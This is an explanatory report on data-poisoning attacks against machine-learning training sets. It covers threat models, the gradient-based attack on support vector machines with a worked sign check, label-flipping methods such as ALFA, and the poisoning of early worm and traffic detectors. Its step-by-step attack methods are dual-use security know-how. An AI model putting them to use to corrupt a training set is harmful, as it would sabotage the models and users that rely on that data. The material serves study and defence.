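# Data poisoning of training sets: attacks on whole models and on chosen groups, from support vector machines to graphs and recommenders

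## What is data poisoning, and what can the attacker change?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds new examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Researchers first encountered the problem in computer security, where spam filters and worm detectors keep learning from traffic that attackers partly create. Any developer who gathers training data from strangers, whether from the open web or from paid crowdworkers, faces the same risk.

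### How a classifier learns

The running example is a spam filter. Its training set is a collection of past emails, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate", usually by a person who read it. Software turns each email into numbers called features, such as how many times the word "watch" appears. A classifier is a rule that takes the features of a new email and returns a label. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters, in the simplest case one weight per word, and training means finding parameters that fit the training set.

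The loss measures how poorly a classifier fits its training data. It is small when the classifier's output agrees with the label and grows as the two diverge. Training reduces the total loss over the training set as far as possible. Most methods do this using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. A small step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

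A low loss on the training emails is weak evidence that the filter will work on new ones, so the developer holds back some labelled emails. The developer uses one batch, the validation set, to make choices such as the filter's settings. The test error is the share of emails that the filter labels wrongly in another batch, which was not used for training or tuning.

All of this assumes that the training emails and the future emails come from the same distribution, a property that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call stationarity in *The security of machine learning*. An attacker who writes part of the training set can easily break that assumption.

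### Poisoning compared with evasion

A spammer can also attack a filter without interfering with its training, by disguising a message until the trained filter lets it through. This is an evasion attack, which changes the input but not the classifier. Barreno and colleagues call such attacks exploratory, and they call attacks through the training data causative.

Their toy example of a causative attack shows the difference. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some time before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" To a filter that only checks which words occur, the two are identical. The recipient leaves the harmless one in the inbox, the filter retrains on it as legitimate mail, and the pitch later gets through with no disguise at all. (The trick fails if the campaign starts before the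 filter retrains. It is also harder for a pitch full of words like "Viagra", which the filter already ties strongly to spam.)

### The threat model: goal, knowledge, capability, budget

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. A threat model for poisoning has four parts, and a claim that an attack "works" means little until all four are specified.

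The goal comes in four kinds:

- An indiscriminate attack raises error over the whole test distribution. The filter becomes so unreliable that its owner switches it off.
- A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few known inputs. A rival's bid for a contract lands in the spam folder.
- A subpopulation attack raises error on a chosen group, including members the attacker has never seen, and nowhere else. All mail in Welsh goes to spam, and English mail arrives as before.
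- A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing. Any email with a certain odd phrase in its footer gets through. Here the attacker has to act twice, on the training data and again on the input.

The line between targeted and indiscriminate attacks is not sharp. Barreno and colleagues treat the range from one input to all inputs as a spectrum, with subpopulation attacks somewhere in the middle. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) classify a 2021 subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues as targeted poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. Papers also use the term "availability attack" differently. Many use it for what this report calls an indiscriminate attack, but Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack that blocks legitimate input, and such an attack can target a single message.

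The attacker's knowledge can range from everything (the training data, the learning algorithm, the final parameters) to very little. Full knowledge is rare in practice, but assuming it gives the worst case, and Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assume that the attacker has the victim's training set, but they acknowledge that this is generally unrealistic and give the usual substitute, similar data from the same source. The attacker trains a surrogate model on that data, computes the poison against it, and hopes that the poison will also damage the victim's model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge work this way. The attacker could in principle use trial and error on the victim's model instead, but would learn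 nothing about a batch of poison until the victim had retrained on it.

Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which test inputs should be misclassified, and that these attacks should not be expected to work on other inputs of the same class. This hardly matters for a targeted attack, but a subpopulation attack is meant to affect unseen members of the chosen group.

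An attacker's capability depends on which parts of the data they can change. Adding examples is often easiest, since few outsiders can get into an existing database but many can contribute to one. Biggio and colleagues give the example of honeypots, decoy machines that collect malware for training. A crowdworker who tags emails controls only the labels, so the only attack available is label flipping, which means attaching wrong labels to ordinary examples. A spammer can write any text, but the recipient decides the label. Attacks that work within this second limit are called clean-label attacks. They change the features slightly and leave a label that a human checker would still accept.

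The budget is how much the attacker may add or change, as a count or as a share of the training data. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into those that need up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more. They are sceptical of the last group because an attacker who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset will seldom control much of it. That group includes clean-label attacks meant to ruin a whole neural network.

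Kearns and Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, that an attacker who freely controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training data can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on new examples at or below ε. Controlling about 9% of the data is enough to defeat a 10% error target, and just under 1% is enough for a 1% target. The theorem concerns guarantees over a broad class of learning problems and does not give the damage to any particular filter.

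### The attacker's problem in symbols

Let D be the honest training data, P the poison, θ the victim's parameters, and V a validation set that the attacker has collected to measure the damage. For an indiscriminate attack that adds examples, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(V, θ(P)) over all P in Δ,

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ P, θ).

The upper line is the attacker's objective, where L is the model's loss on V and Δ is the collection of poison sets that the threat model allows, given the attacker's capability and budget. The lower line is the victim's training step, where T is the training loss on honest data and poison together. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with a second optimisation inside it.

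The upper line changes with the attacker's goal. For targeted attacks, Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed in 2017 to minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(W, θ(P)), where W holds the target inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to get. The second term pushes the model to give the targets those labels, while the first keeps it accurate on everything else so that nobody notices the attack.

For most models, no formula gives θ(P), so the only way to find out what a candidate poison set does is to train a model on it. There are usually too many candidates to try them all. An attacker who may flip 10 labels in a training set of 1,000 emails has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to choose from, and each needs its own training run. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best flips is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

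If the attacker can vary features continuously, the gradient of the validation loss shows which way to move a poison point to increase that loss. The point affects the loss only through θ(P), so the calculation must account for how the point changes the result of the victim's training. Biggio and colleagues found an exact way to do this for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. For large neural networks, the same calculation takes a lot of time and memory. Even a correct gradient leads only to a nearby local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest.

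### A small example: moving an average

The average of a set of numbers is a model simple enough to poison by hand. It is the value with the smallest total squared distance to those numbers, so computing it is a kind of training with squared distance as the loss.

An attacker who can insert a single example with any value can move a dataset's average anywhere. If a hundred clean values average 0, inserting 101 brings both the sum and the count to 101, so the average becomes 1. Inserting 10,100 instead would make the average 100.

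If the system now rejects anything above 10, one insertion of 10 moves the average to 10/101, a little less than 0.1, and the attacker needs twelve such insertions to reach 1. In general, k insertions at a cap of c among n honest values move the average by ck/(n + k). Since k/(n + k) is the poison's share of the data, the damage is the share times the cap. The harm therefore stays small when both the cap and the number of insertions are small. A cap alone gives only weak protection, because the attacker can keep adding values, and a limit on insertions alone gives none, because a single value can be arbitrarily large.

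*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applies the same analysis to a simple intrusion detector. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past network traffic and flags whatever falls outside. It retrains only on points that fell inside, which caps how far each new point can lie from the current average. The attacker's best plan is to keep placing points on the edge of the sphere, on the side where the future intrusion lies. With N honest points at the start, the first insertion moves the centre by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on. The steps shrink because the average includes the attacker's earlier points. Adding them up shows that moving the centre by d radii takes at least N(eᵈ − 1) insertions. For a hundred honest points, that is at least 172 insertions to move one radius and 639 to move two, even if every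 new point comes from the attacker.

Some detectors of this family are easier to poison. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can subvert the basic version of their detector with an amount of poison that grows only linearly. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), they proved that suitable external constraints put a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain, and tests on real web traffic supported the bounds. For the simplest form of the support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues also had to restrict where the attack point may lie, because the validation loss otherwise rises without limit as the point moves outward.

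### Poisoning before 2012

Poisoning attacks on machine learning date from 2006 or earlier. A common belief is that attacks on machine learning began in 2014, when researchers fooled image classifiers with invisible changes to pictures, but Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call this a misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Early data poisoning attacks targeted defences against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. A system called Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and extracted the byte strings that a worm's copies had in common, so that firewalls could block them. Its developers reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious traffic was harmless. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) simulated a worm that produces the harmless traffic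 itself. The worm sent a decoy with each infection attempt. The decoy shared random strings with the attempt but lacked the bytes needed to break in, which steered Polygraph towards the random strings.

Polygraph could build three types of signature. With one decoy per attempt, or 50% noise, all three failed together in 44% of runs for one choice of decoy text and 20% for another. With two decoys the figures rose to 62% and 85%. So crafted noise did its harm well below the 80% mark, although at 50% Polygraph still found some usable signature more often than not. (The software was not public, and Perdisci and colleagues tested their own reconstruction.)

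The decoys were harmless traffic mislabelled as worms, which a more careful first sorting would keep out. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed that an attacker can also mislead the training when every example is a genuine worm with the right label. Their target was the type of signature that matches only traffic containing every string found in all worm samples so far. If the worm has 400 useless strings and each copy carries each string with probability 0.995, about 242 of them will have appeared in all of the first 100 samples and entered the signature. A new copy has all 242 only about 30% of the time, so by their formula the signature misses about 70% of new infections. They calculated that such tricks would let a worm that Polygraph could have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines reach 33%.

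The next target was a traffic monitor, which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The detector learns the few main patterns in which a network's traffic normally varies and raises an alarm when too much traffic departs from them. The attacker sends erratic junk along one route for a week. The detector learns to treat this variation as normal, so it is more likely to miss a flood of traffic on that route the week after. On data from the Abilene backbone network, the detector missed 4% of such floods after training on clean data, and 24% when junk had raised traffic on the route's links by an average of 10% during training. When the attacker instead increased traffic gradually, by only 5% from one week to the next, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues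 (2009) built a defence for the same detector in *Antidote*.

Barreno and colleagues introduced the term "causative attack" in March 2006 for any attack that alters training through influence over the training data. Kearns and Li had treated the theory thirteen years earlier, as Barreno and colleagues noted, so Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are generous in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* when they credit the Barreno group with introducing poisoning attacks altogether. Biggio and colleagues, who attacked the support vector machine in 2012, defined poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points, and wrote that earlier work had covered only simple anomaly detectors. The worm signature attacks do not quite fit that description, but they exploited weaknesses that their inventors had spotted by studying one particular system, whereas Biggio and colleagues computed the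 damaging example from the mathematics of the learner.

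## How did Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poison a support vector machine?

Biggio and colleagues added one example with a wrong label to the training set of a support vector machine (SVM). They then changed the example in many tiny steps, each in the direction that most increased the trained classifier's loss on validation data. With an SVM, the attacker can use an exact formula to calculate how a small change in one example affects the trained classifier, without retraining it for every direction in which the example could move. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which gave it the Test of Time Award ten years later. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the awards committee counted it among the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

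### The support vector machine

An SVM sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1. Let +1 stand for spam. In the simplest version, the SVM gives each email a score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x holds the email's features, w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant called the bias. A positive score means spam. The points with a score of exactly zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more.

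Many boundaries may separate the same training set. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. If w is scaled so that those examples score +1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a wider margin means smaller weights.

Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the SVM tolerates violations at a price. The price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for an example with label y. It is zero for an example on or beyond the margin on its correct side, 1 for an example exactly on the boundary, and it keeps growing in a straight line as the example moves further onto the wrong side. Training minimises

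½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the developer chooses C. A large C makes violations expensive, so the SVM follows individual examples more closely.

At the solution, w equals Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of the training examples. The weights αᵢ are called dual variables. Each lies between 0 and C, and the two classes have the same total. The value of αᵢ divides the training examples into three kinds:

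- Reserve points have αᵢ = 0. They lie beyond the margin on their correct side, and removing one leaves the classifier as it was.
- Margin support vectors have αᵢ between 0 and C and lie exactly on the margin.
- Error support vectors have αᵢ = C. They lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and they pull on the boundary as hard as C allows.

A straight boundary often separates the classes poorly. The score can also be written as Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, which involves the training examples only through the products xᵢ·x. A developer can replace those products with another measure of similarity K(xᵢ, x), called a kernel. This has the same effect as training a linear SVM on many more features, without computing them, and lets the boundary curve in the original space. A popular choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as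 they move apart. The plain product is called the linear kernel.

### From one moving point to a gradient

The attacker adds an example xₐ to the training set, fixing its label yₐ in advance and searching only for its position. Biggio and colleagues started the search by copying a training example from one class and giving it the label of the other.

The attacker wants to maximise the hinge loss on a validation set,

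L(xₐ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)),

where f comes from an SVM trained on the honest data and the attack point together. Counting misclassified examples would be more natural, but that count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Let gₖ = yₖ f(xₖ) − 1, the amount by which validation example k clears the margin. The loss on that example is max(0, −gₖ), and the attacker wants gₖ to fall.

Let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). Then

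gₖ = Σⱼ Qₖⱼαⱼ + Qₖₐαₐ + yₖb − 1,

where j runs over the honest training examples. When the attack point moves a little, Qₖₐ changes directly, because the attack point is now more or less similar to example k. The other dual variables and the bias change indirectly, because the SVM retrains. With d for a small change,

dgₖ = Qₖₛ dα + αₐ dQₖₐ + yₖ db.

The subscript s stands for the margin support vectors. Only their dual variables can shift, since reserve points stay at 0 and error support vectors stay at C. This holds if the step is small enough that no example changes from one kind to another.

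The unknowns are dα and db, and they follow from the conditions that any trained SVM satisfies. After the step, the margin support vectors must still lie exactly on the margin, and the dual variables of the two classes must still balance:

Qₛₛ dα + αₐ dQₛₐ + yₛ db = 0

yₛᵀ dα = 0.

With 20 margin support vectors, these are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. Cauwenberghs and Poggio had used the same conditions in 2001 to update an SVM when a new example arrives. With r = Qₛₛ⁻¹yₛ and ζ = yₛᵀr, the solution is

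db = −(αₐ/ζ) rᵀ dQₛₐ

dα = −(αₐ/ζ)(ζQₛₛ⁻¹ − r rᵀ) dQₛₐ.

The calculation treats αₐ as a constant. This is exact if the attack point is an error support vector, because αₐ then stays at C. A mislabelled copy is normally an error support vector at the start.

Putting the solution into the formula for dgₖ gives

dgₖ = αₐ(Mₖ dQₛₐ + dQₖₐ), where Mₖ = −(1/ζ)(Qₖₛ(ζQₛₛ⁻¹ − r rᵀ) + yₖrᵀ).

The loss on example k is −gₖ if gₖ is negative and zero otherwise. So the change in total loss is

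dL = −αₐ Σ (Mₖ dQₛₐ + dQₖₐ), summed over the validation examples with gₖ < 0.

Applying this formula to each feature of the attack point gives the gradient. For a picture with hundreds of pixels, the same inverse matrix works for every pixel, which saves a lot of computation. The attacker scales the gradient to length one, moves the attack point a small fixed distance along it, updates the SVM with Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method, and computes a new gradient. The process stops when a step no longer raises the validation loss by more than a set threshold. Biggio and colleagues kept the steps small rather than searching for the best step length at each round, as optimisers often do, because every trial of a long step would require an SVM update that takes a lot of computation.

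### A missing minus sign

The gradient printed in the 2012 paper lacks the minus sign, so anyone who programs the formula as printed will move the attack point the wrong way. The sign contradicts the paper's own definition of the loss as a sum of −gₖ. The printed sum also runs over all validation examples, although the text says to count only those with a loss. The version in the conference proceedings lacks a factor ζ in front of Qₛₛ⁻¹, which a later revision restored.

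Biggio, Corona and colleagues repeated the derivation with the same wrong sign in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The SVM gradient in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) has the minus sign and covers only validation points with a positive loss. The error curves in the 2012 paper rise as the attack proceeds, so the mistake is presumably in the printed formula and not in the code.

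Four training points are enough to check the sign by hand, using a linear kernel and C = 1. Two positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a negative one lies at (−1, 0). The attack point is labelled negative and lies at (0, h), with h between 0 and 1. The examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are then margin support vectors with α = ½, the other two points are error support vectors with α = 1, and the trained SVM has w = (1, −h) and b = 0. The boundary is vertical at h = 0 and tilts as h increases.

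Suppose the validation set has two positive examples, at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their scores are 1 − 2h and 1 + 2h. The first example has a loss of 2h, and the second has none. The SVM misclassifies the first once h exceeds ½. The total loss rises by 2 for each unit of h, so the attacker should move the point up.

The margin support vectors lie at height zero, so dQₛₐ is zero for a vertical move and only dQₖₐ matters. It is −2 per unit of h for the first validation example and +2 for the second, so the sum in the printed formula gives a gradient of zero. Restricting the sum to the example with a loss gives −2, which would move the point down. Including the minus sign gives the correct gradient of +2.

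The example also shows why the steps must be small. At h = 1 the attack point reaches the margin on the negative side and becomes a margin support vector. Above that height, αₐ falls as 1/h² and the tilt of the boundary falls as 1/h, so the loss peaks at h = 1. A formula that still assumed αₐ = 1 would wrongly predict that the loss keeps rising.

### Kernels, limits on position and failed starts

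The gradient depends on the attack point's position only through the kernel values in Qₛₐ and Qₖₐ, so using a different kernel changes only the derivatives of those values. For the linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, xₐ) with respect to xₐ is xᵢ. For the RBF kernel it is 2γK(xᵢ, xₐ)(xᵢ − xₐ), a vector directed from the attack point towards xᵢ that shrinks when the two are far apart. Both derivatives are directions in the space of the original features, such as pixels or word counts.

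Attackers need this because they can submit a real input, such as a picture, but not a point in the kernel's implicit feature space. Earlier methods for nonlinear kernels, including Kloft and Laskov's, found the damaging point in that implicit space, and the attacker then had to look for a real input that matched it. Pixel values translate directly into a picture, but turning feature values back into an email can be harder because a spam filter may process text in ways that are hard to reverse. Biggio and colleagues left that problem open.

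With a linear kernel, Biggio and colleagues confined the attack point to a box, because an error support vector adds αₐyₐxₐ to the weights, so its effect grows the further out it lies. The weights stay bounded wherever the attack point lies, so their description of the loss surface as unbounded is slightly too strong. An SVM with zero weights would have an objective value of at most 2C times the number of examples in the smaller class, so the trained SVM's ½‖w‖² cannot exceed that amount. The loss may still keep rising far beyond the clean data, where the attack point would no longer resemble any real input. With an RBF kernel, a very distant point has almost no similarity to any other, so the search tends to find a peak nearer the data.

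A poorly chosen starting point can halt the attack, because the whole gradient is multiplied by αₐ. If the attack point ends up beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, it becomes a reserve point, and both αₐ and the gradient drop to zero. Biggio and colleagues warn that this can happen when the starting point is too close to the boundary. Starting from a mislabelled copy of a point deep in the other class makes it less likely.

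The defender also has some control over the factor αₐ, because it can never exceed C. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* notes that αₐ is larger when the model is weakly regularised, which for an SVM means a large C. Choosing a small C limits the influence of any single training example, poisoned or not.

### What one added point did

Biggio and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two features, where they could check the result by brute force. Each class was a round Gaussian cloud, centred at (−1.5, 0) or (1.5, 0), with variance 0.6 in each direction. The training set had 25 points per class and the validation set 500. To map the true loss surface, they placed an attack point at each location on a square grid and trained a separate SVM each time.

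With the linear kernel, the gradient method moved the attack point to a corner of its permitted box. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to be the position with the highest classification error in the area. The damage was modest, as the colour scales on Biggio and colleagues' error maps only run up to about 6% for the linear kernel and 3.5% for the RBF kernel. The test was useful mainly for showing that the search finds good positions and that hinge loss is a reasonable stand-in for classification error.

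The better-known results come from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. For example, the attacker took an image of a 7, labelled it as a 1, and changed its pixels over several hundred steps.

In the runs they showed, one such picture, just under 1% of the training data, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The first point on each error curve shows the effect of the mislabelled picture before any change to its pixels, and the error there was much lower. So most of the damage came from optimising the pixels, not from the wrong label alone.

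The attack straightened the foot of the 7 so that it looked more like a 1, made the lower part of the 9 rounder, like that of an 8, and added a ring of noise around the 4, which made it look more like a 0. A person checking labels might therefore have trouble spotting the attack, though Biggio and colleagues did not test this.

In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues explain that these numbers are the best of five runs for each digit pair, each from a different starting picture. In a second experiment, they added several attack points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. Attack points then had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The second experiment gives a better estimate of what a typical attempt achieves, while the single-picture result shows what a lucky or patient attacker could do.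 Error rose steadily as the share of poison grew to 8%, but it varied widely between runs, which the researchers attribute to the small samples.

Small training sets probably also made the attack easier. A linear SVM on these images has 784 weights, and 100 clean images are too few to determine many of them well, so one carefully crafted image can shift the boundary in directions that the clean images barely constrain. The experiment doesn't show how many images an attacker would need against the full MNIST training set, a question that later work on larger models and datasets took up.

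Biggio and colleagues optimised the attack point on the validation images, and the error there was higher than on the test images. They attribute the gap to the smaller validation sample, but some of it is to be expected when an attacker tunes a point to those particular images.

The attacker in these experiments knew the whole training set, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues left poisoning with a surrogate to future work. Their chapter did test surrogates for evasion, against a detector of malicious PDF files trained on 500 samples. An attacker who had only 100 other samples, plus the detector's labels for them, evaded it almost as often as one who knew everything. This suggests that surrogates could help with poisoning too, but does not show it, because in poisoning the surrogate has to predict how the victim's model will change after retraining.

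The attacker also chose the label of the added point, which a spammer usually cannot do. Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggest that replacing the hinge loss with a loss that stops growing beyond a certain point might defend against the attack by limiting the influence of any single example. The training problem would then be harder to solve and may have several local solutions.

### Attacks that only flip labels

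Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied label flipping in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), a year before they published the attack with a moving point. Their method guesses many sets of labels to flip, trains an SVM on each, and keeps the set that causes the highest test error.

The guesses are partly random, but the method favours examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly by a wide margin. These reserve points have no influence on the boundary, and flipping the label of one is likely to turn it into a support vector. The method also draws a random boundary for each guess and favours flips on its two sides that push the trained boundary the same way. Coordinated flips like these can rotate the boundary instead of cancelling out, as scattered flips tend to do.

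Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), replaced the guessing with an optimisation called ALFA. They looked for a relabelled training set that the original SVM fits very badly but a newly trained SVM fits well. Training on those labels should move the boundary far from its original position.

ALFA first allows each label to be partly flipped, by any amount from 0 to 1. It then alternates between two standard problems: training an SVM on the current mixture of labels, and choosing the best mixture for that SVM within the budget. This usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, after which ALFA fully flips the labels with the largest values. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds. The researchers also tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, but stopped after a month on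 a 12-core machine.

On artificial data with 100 training examples, flipping 20 labels with ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then measured on ten real datasets what share of labels an attacker must flip to raise the error to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. They compared ALFA with random flips and with a simple rule that flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary. The table gives their results for six of the datasets, with 200 training examples each.

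| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| a9a | 43.7% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
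| satimage | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel, the furthest-first rule did better than ALFA on four of the ten datasets at this training size, and even random flips did better on the dna data. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's own figures therefore contradict their statement that ALFA also needed the fewest flips with the linear kernel. The figure for covtype is very low, but the RBF SVM already misclassified more than a third of those test examples before any flips.

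Larger training sets made the RBF SVM harder to ruin. On the acoustic data, ALFA had to flip 2.9% of 100 labels, 7.1% of 200 and 7.8% of 300. Most of the other datasets showed the same trend. For the linear kernel, the percentage of labels it had to flip stayed roughly constant, so the number of flips grew in proportion to the training set.

The two groups later worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022), which compared improved versions of both attacks with two new ones. One new attack treats labels as continuous numbers and uses gradient ascent, as the 2012 attack did. The other combines single label flips into groups, keeping the groups that raise the error most. This grouping method was often the most damaging, though it took much more computing time. On one artificial pattern, it raised an RBF SVM's error from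 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 20 of 200 labels. On real data with 500 training examples, all four attacks raised the error to close to 50% by flipping 20% of the labels, while random flips and the simple distance rules barely reached 30%.

These results complicate the case for using the RBF kernel as a protection. Earlier theory had recommended kernels with bounded values because they limit the effect of an example with extreme features. Label flipping uses no extreme features, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that a curved boundary can be easier to distort than a straight one. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also tested an SVM that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had modified in 2011 to cope with label noise. It withstood random flips, but ALFA still damaged it badly.

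## How far can a small share of poison degrade a whole model?

The damage depends mostly on the model and the data. With poison equal to 3% of the clean training data, published attacks have raised the error of a linear spam filter by about 32 percentage points. The same share of poison raised error by only 2 or 3 points for a linear classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, and by about 1 point for a small neural network trained on all ten digits.

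### The Kearns and Li limit

The share ε/(1 + ε) in Kearns and Li's theorem is the attacker's share of the training set after adding εn examples to n honest ones. So poison equal to 3% of the honest data rules out any general guarantee of less than 3% error.

Suppose, for example, that a spam filter's training set has 1,000 honest emails, including 30 parking notices, all legitimate, and that nothing else in the set shows how to classify a parking notice. An attacker adds 30 more parking notices labelled as spam, which make up about 2.9% of the resulting 1,030 emails. The filter now has 30 examples with each label and no basis for choosing between them. If it chooses spam, it misclassifies every future parking notice, which is 3% of all mail.

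The damage may be smaller on real data, because the other 970 emails usually do contain hints. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) note in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that most of this theory concerns worst-case distributions, not ones that arise in practice. But the damage can exceed ε, because a particular learner may respond so badly to a few examples that it also gets the rest of the mail wrong.

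### From one poison point to many

Biggio and colleagues had an exact gradient for the support vector machine. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) recount how Mei and Zhu (2015) brought attacks of this kind into one framework for convex learners, whose training loss has no local minima besides the global one. The framework replaces the victim's training with the condition that the gradient g of the training loss is zero, which holds when training ends.

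If the poison point x moves by dx, the parameters w must move by some dw that keeps g at zero:

H dw + G dx = 0, so dw = −H⁻¹G dx.

H describes how g changes with the parameters, and G describes how g changes with the poison point. For example, the average w of n honest values and one poison value minimizes the training loss ½Σ(w − xᵢ)², so g is Σ(w − xᵢ), H is n + 1 and G is −1. Moving the poison value by 1 therefore moves the average by 1/(n + 1), which matches the direct calculation.

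For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network with 450,000 parameters would need a matrix of about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached its minimum quite precisely. Developers often stop training a neural network well before that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues got around this by treating training as a series of steps. Gradient descent computes each set of parameters, w₁ to w_T, from the one before, so a change in the poison point carries through to w_T. Their method works backwards from w_T, adding up the poison point's influence at each step. Storing every set of parameters would take too much memory, so the method reconstructs them by undoing the updates one by one. The reconstruction is approximate because it undoes each step with the gradient at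 the later position. The running time grows in proportion to T, which they set between 60 and 200.

On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poison making up 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. Adding 10 poison images to 1,000 clean images of three different digits barely changed the error of a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, rose from 2% to 4.3%. Random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

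Following a gradient can also end at a poor local maximum. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, chose the outcome first. The attacker picks a target model that makes the desired errors, then looks for data that will lead the victim to it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison so far.
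2. Find the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the poison.

Suya and colleagues proved that, for convex learners with suitable regularisation, the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T, where T is the number of poison points added. The attack requires one round of training per point. Adding two copies of each point at a time halved the running time and reduced effectiveness only slightly.

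They also proved a lower bound on the poison needed. Suppose the target model's total loss on the clean data is 500 higher than the clean model's, and no permitted example favours the target by more than 2. Training will then keep preferring the clean model until the attacker has added at least 250 examples. (The full formula also accounts for regularisation.)

The table shows their results for linear SVMs on two tasks. The MNIST task is to tell 1s from 7s. The Dogfish task is to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, using 2,048 features that a pretrained network computes from each image.

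| Task and clean training set | Clean accuracy | Poison points | Poison relative to clean data | Accuracy after attack | Lower bound on points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 (13,007) | 98.9% | 1,737 | 13% | 94.6% | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 98.9% | 5,458 | 42% | 90.2% | 3,850 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 98.9% | 6,192 | 48% | 85.9% | 4,904 |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 98.5% | 32 | 1.8% | 89.8% | 15 |
| Dogfish | 98.5% | 89 | 4.9% | 82.0% | 45 |
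| Dogfish | 98.5% | 169 | 9.4% | 71.7% | 83 |

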